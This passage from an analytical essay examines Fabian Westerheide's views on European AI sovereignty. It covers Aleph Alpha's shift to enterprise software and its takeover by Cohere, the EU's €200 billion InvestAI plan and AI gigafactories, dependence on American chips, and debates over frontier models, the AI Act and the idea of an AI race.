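The review also lends some support to Westerheide's 2019 remark about existing industry, though for a reason he did not give in the published passage. The OECD found that German manufacturers were slower than other sectors to adopt AI. The AI Association had complained in 2018 that established companies hesitated to use AI and that sales took longer in Europe than elsewhere. If manufacturers are slow to buy AI, founders have little reason to build it for them, and Germany will lack the kind of AI firm Westerheide wanted, however much the state spends on research.

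German policy has since put more emphasis on industry and sovereignty. In July 2025 the federal government adopted a High-Tech Agenda for key technologies. The industry blog Xpert.Digital quotes an official of the Federation of German Industries as saying that the government had apparently understood that innovation was no longer optional. The same month, Bitkom (2025) was still calling for investment by institutional investors, completion of the European capital markets union and public procurement that suits startups. Several of these demands resemble those in the 2018 startup plan.

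Private investment has increased in some areas. The Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a German commission on competition and AI, reports about €12 billion of investment in large data centre projects in 2025 and a record of more than 3,500 new startups that year. It says 27 percent of startups have some connection to AI, a much broader criterion than Asgard used in 2018. The commission still wants Germany to catch up immediately in cloud services and high-performance computing.

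Westerheide later also criticised the state's slowness. In a podcast with Dietmar Fischer, recorded about a decade after Rise of AI began, he argued that policy, capital allocation and digital administration all move too slowly to keep pace with AI, according to Fischer's programme notes. The German strategy's record up to 2023 supports the point about administration better than the call for a larger federal budget.

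## Sovereignty, computing power and European AI models since 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people in German offices were soon using American language models. This made Westerheide's old worry about dependence easier to explain. According to his biography on the Rise of AI website, his goal is to make Europe a "strong and sovereign player" in AI.

### "Die KI-Nation" and the case for sovereignty

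Westerheide's 2024 book, *Die KI-Nation* ("The AI Nation"), is subtitled "Between Dystopia and Utopia". The AI Speakers Agency, which takes bookings for him, describes it as a strategic vision of German leadership in a world economy driven by AI instead of fossil fuels. Cyber Security Speakers adds that it offers guidance on using AI ethically and effectively. Neither blurb gives the book's reasoning, and no extract or review that sets it out has been found.

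Westerheide's 2017 argument about digital monopolies gives one reason why AI makes countries powerful. A government with authority over a dominant supplier has some power over that supplier's foreign customers.

How much power a supplier has over its customers depends on how they use the technology. If a German insurer's claims software sends every letter to an American model over the internet, the software stops working the day the supplier ends access. If the insurer runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the software keeps working, though the model slowly becomes outdated.

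In November 2026, Arthur Mensch, who heads the French model developer Mistral, warned that European companies could lose access to the best American and Chinese models if governments came to treat AI as a weapon of war (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI als Kriegswaffe?*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in this warning, since Mistral sells an alternative to those models. Hennig argued in the newspaper taz that European AI strategy should aim for technical sovereignty and that the risk was too great to delay any further (*Die gefährliche Abhängigkeit von den USA*, 2026).

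According to Rise of AI's summary of a September 2024 interview with the news channel n-tv, Westerheide called for more capital, data and customers for Europe's AI sector. He also recommended a strategy focused on a niche and wanted the government to act more decisively on digitalisation. He had already asked for capital and data in 2017, but the emphasis on customers and the advice to find a niche are newer. The niche advice fits poorly with his earlier view that each digital market has one winner.

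Four months earlier, an interview with him had run under the headline question of whether the AI train had really already left. Rise of AI's press page reproduces the question and the introduction to the interview, but not his answer. The conference has been optimistic. In the 2024 programme, Rise of AI (2024), the hosts wrote that AI "could bring the next Golden Age for humankind", and they gave the 2025 conference the theme ["Good News from Europe"].

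### Aleph Alpha's change of course

On n-tv, Westerheide was discussing Aleph Alpha, a company that Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach had founded in Heidelberg in 2019. It developed foundation models, large models that a company trains once on huge amounts of data and then adapts to many tasks. In March 2024, *How Jonas Andrulis aims to strengthen Germany as an AI base* (Lüber, 2024) still described the company's aim as building advanced models in Germany that could compete with global rivals. Aleph Alpha had announced more than $500 million in funding a few months earlier, including research money and customer commitments as well as investment in shares.

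In early September 2024 Aleph Alpha gave up that contest. A company directory, Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha*, describes the change as a move from training foundation models to making software for businesses. The new product, PhariaAI, lets a company or public authority run AI applications on its own servers or on STACKIT, a German cloud service. STACKIT belongs to the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl.

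Aleph Alpha released its own model, but it had only 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Meta had published one with 405 billion that July. News of the change spread slowly. On 7 September, Fortune still ran a Bloomberg article about the company by Bergen (2024) under the headline *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement*.

Rise of AI calls Westerheide a strong supporter of the company and of Andrulis, so he was not a neutral observer. It does not mention whether he held shares in the company. The two investments that Cyber Security Speakers names are in other companies, Merantix and Micropsi Industries.

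His two pieces of advice are in tension, because a developer needs enormous amounts of capital to match the best American models but much less to settle for a niche. Both can make sense for Europe as a whole, but a single company has to choose, and Aleph Alpha chose the niche. Roth, in *NZZ*, summarises a Swiss newspaper article in which some people saw this as a setback for a company once celebrated as "Europe's OpenAI", while experts saw an opportunity to build a sovereign European cloud.

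On 27 April 2026 a German startup news page, *Aleph Alpha*, reported that Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI for businesses, was taking over the company, whose niche had not kept it independent. Europe Alternatives dates the merger announcement to 24 April, values the combined company at $20 billion and no longer lists Andrulis among the managing directors. It notes that regulators still had to approve the deal.

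Aleph Alpha still had its own entry in the German parliament's lobbying register on 31 July (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH*, 2026). The takeover may nevertheless have gone through by then, because a subsidiary can keep its own entry. After a takeover, German customers may still be able to run the software on German servers, but a company under Canadian leadership would decide how to develop it.

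### Would more public customers have helped?

Westerheide's calls for customers and for digitalisation in his n-tv comments are connected in practice, because a government that digitises its offices has to buy software. The summary of his comments does not make this connection.

Aleph Alpha already had public customers. Officials in Baden-Württemberg, for example, tested F13, a text assistant built on its technology. But such contracts are small compared with the cost of advanced models. If a state bought 100,000 licences at €20 each a month, the supplier would receive €24 million a year. It would need nearly twenty years to take in as much as the funding Aleph Alpha announced in 2023, and even that funding did not keep the company competing to build advanced models.

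Private demand was also slow to develop. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's review *3 Jahre ChatGPT* finds that German companies are adopting large language models slowly and experimentally. Companies need applications that are reliable, legally safe and profitable, and the models raise doubts on these points, partly because their developers do not disclose the sources of their training data. A European supplier could gain an advantage by being open about its data, but its product would still have to work about as well as its competitors'.

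Public demand therefore seems to help companies that build applications more than companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A government can also protect itself by requiring in the contract that the software work with several models and keep running on public servers if the supplier is sold. With those terms, a German authority would be less exposed to the sale of Aleph Alpha than if it had relied only on the supplier being German.

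### The EU's €200 billion

The EU has meanwhile adopted much of the language Westerheide uses. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Private investors had pledged €150 billion of this over five years, and the EU was to add €50 billion.

In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission explained how Europe would use the money and set out measures on data, skills and simpler rules. The plan's most expensive proposal is the AI gigafactory, a very large data centre for training advanced models. The Commission wants up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and set aside €20 billion of the InvestAI target for them. The 2018 startup plan included no similar proposal.

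In October 2025 the Commission added the Apply AI strategy, which promotes AI use in fields such as health, energy and manufacturing. It comes with about €1 billion, mostly from existing programmes, and encourages public authorities to consider European products first. No comment by Westerheide on either plan or on the €200 billion has turned up, though he may have made one.

The table compares the European sums with the 2026 capital spending plans of four American companies, which Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

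| Plan | Sum | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InvestAI, total target | €200 billion | Five years for the private pledges |
| InvestAI, gigafactories | €20 billion | Several years |
| Apply AI strategy | About €1 billion | Initial funding |
| Amazon | About $220 billion | 2026 |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 2026 |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 2026 |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 2026 |

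The four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion in one year. At $1.15 to the euro, the InvestAI target is worth $230 billion, or $46 billion a year over five years. The companies' upper figure is about 16 times that annual amount, and at that rate they would spend the equivalent of the whole gigafactory budget in just over eleven days.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and the American companies build some of their data centres in Europe. More spending also does not necessarily produce better models. DGAP's *Das KI-Momentum ergreifen* (2025), a paper from the German Council on Foreign Relations, points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched established American systems through better algorithms and more efficient training. Still, efficiency alone could not comfortably make up for a factor of 16, particularly since the American companies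 can copy published methods.

Progress has been slow. By the summer of 2025, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states in building gigafactories. In 2026, Antonio Krüger, head of the research centre DFKI, gave the opening speech on European AI sovereignty at Westerheide's tenth Rise of AI conference. DFKI's *Europe's best chance for AI leadership* reports that he saw talent, infrastructure and industrial data as Europe's main advantages, but it still refers to the gigafactories as an ambition.

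### Public money for foreign chips

Much of the budget for a European data centre full of American chips goes to the United States. Splitting the €20 billion equally among five gigafactories would give each €4 billion. If a gigafactory bought 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about €2.6 billion, or nearly two thirds of its share. DGAP notes that American companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft effectively control the hardware and cloud services on which European AI depends.

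Germany's flagship project also depends on American technology. DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026) reports that Deutsche Telekom opened its Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026, after only six months of planning and building, to reduce reliance on American computing providers. The cloud still uses chips from the American company Nvidia. The EU's plans for sovereign clouds could still include American companies too, according to Ströbele Romero's *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (2026).

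Supporters can reply that owning chips is safer than renting them, because a cloud provider can close an account, while nobody in Washington can easily switch off a chip in Munich. Europe could then run its technology but not build or replace it, and would again need American consent for the next generation of chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips could be exported to 17 EU countries, including Poland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect.

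This objection applies mainly to the EU's plans. Westerheide's 2017 proposals and 2024 comments called for investment in companies and did not mention data centres. The objection still partly applies to his approach, since a newly funded AI startup may spend much of its money on American cloud services.

### Frontier models or industrial uses

In 2024 a discussion paper from EFI, the commission of experts that advises the German government on research and innovation, presented a choice between developing industrial markets and making a major attempt at European foundation models. One of its theses was that Germany and Europe had already fallen too far behind on such models. In *We are at the very forefront of research*, an interview by Lüber (2025), the computer scientist Kristian Kersting found the EU's €200 billion impressive but saw Europe's strength in concrete business applications.

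Ströbele Romero reports that by late 2026 the Commission, too, was backing industrial uses instead of developing its own top models. Cornelißen's *Mistral-Chef* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic and wants European companies to build applications on models they buy from others. Mensch replied in an essay titled "Build or surrender" that Europe had made this mistake with the internet by building applications on other people's platforms. Jarek Kutylowski, the head of the German translation company DeepL, took a similar view.

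The executives' positions match their businesses, since Mensch sells models and Junestrand buys them. Junestrand has the stronger argument about cost, given the spending figures above, but Mensch has the stronger one about control, because an application company that loses access to its model has little left to sell. Europe could compromise by keeping its models good enough to replace foreign ones in an emergency, even if they are not the best. That would cost much less than leading the field, but somebody would have to pay for models that most customers would not choose in normal times.

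People who want Europe to concentrate on industry largely agree with Westerheide, who in 2019 wanted more AI companies that served existing German industry and in 2024 recommended a niche. The sharper criticism of him comes from those who oppose such specialisation. In Bechtle's *We already have everything we need for technological success*, Tina Klüwer, who has written a book on Germany's technological future, expects large general models to remain the standard and does not want Europe to "focus on countless niches". The title echoes Westerheide's words to the Bundestag, but Klüwer includes capital in what is already available, whereas he thought it was missing.

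### Regulation as an obstacle

Many German politicians blame European rules for the gap. In September 2026 Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary for digital affairs, warned that Europe focused too much on regulation and was falling behind the United States and China. Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026) reports that he also wanted companies to invest more in AI data centres.

These rules come mainly from the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that sets duties according to a system's risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. They have additional safety duties if a model could pose a large-scale risk, which the law presumes if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

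Aleph Alpha's history suggests that the law was not the main obstacle. The company stopped competing for the best models in September 2024, eleven months before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Its new model was also far too small to trigger the additional duties, which apply above a threshold of training computation. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with 7 billion parameters would reach the threshold only after about 240 trillion tokens, many times the number developers normally use for a model of that size.

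Even before they take effect, rules can still discourage investors, and the strict duties for high-risk uses matter more to companies that build applications than to model developers. In November 2025, the Commission itself proposed delaying those duties. But clear rules can also help sales, since the companies in KAS's review want legal certainty before they buy.

Westerheide's conference has given the AI Act a good deal of attention. Hahn reports in *70 years we've been working towards this* that the 2023 conference took place shortly before a parliamentary vote on the law, and the programme for Rise of AI 2025 included the law again. No statement on the law by Westerheide himself has been found. In the n-tv summary he names capital, data, customers and slow digitalisation as the problems, so the objection applies more to Jarzombek than to him.

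### The idea of a race

AI development is unlike a race because it has no single course or winner. US companies design the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. So even the United States, the apparent leader, depends on the cooperation of foreign companies. DeepSeek's success shows that a company can start late and still catch up.

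This is a fair objection to Westerheide's 2017 argument about monopolies. It affects his later position less, because a "sovereign player" does not have to lead. Europe could give up that goal and still want enough control over important parts of the technology to bargain with the other players, as the Netherlands can with ASML.

Blankertz (2026) also rejects that aim in *Gegen Abhängigkeiten braucht es mehr Solidarität statt Abgrenzung*. She argues that the EU's sovereignty plans copy Donald Trump's logic that might makes right and even deepen Europe's dependence. She would rather have societies decide together how digital technology can serve the common good. She criticises the EU and the general call for sovereignty, not Westerheide specifically, but her criticism applies to his goal too. But cooperation requires willing partners, and a European company that loses access to an American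 model needs a replacement before its government has found such partners.
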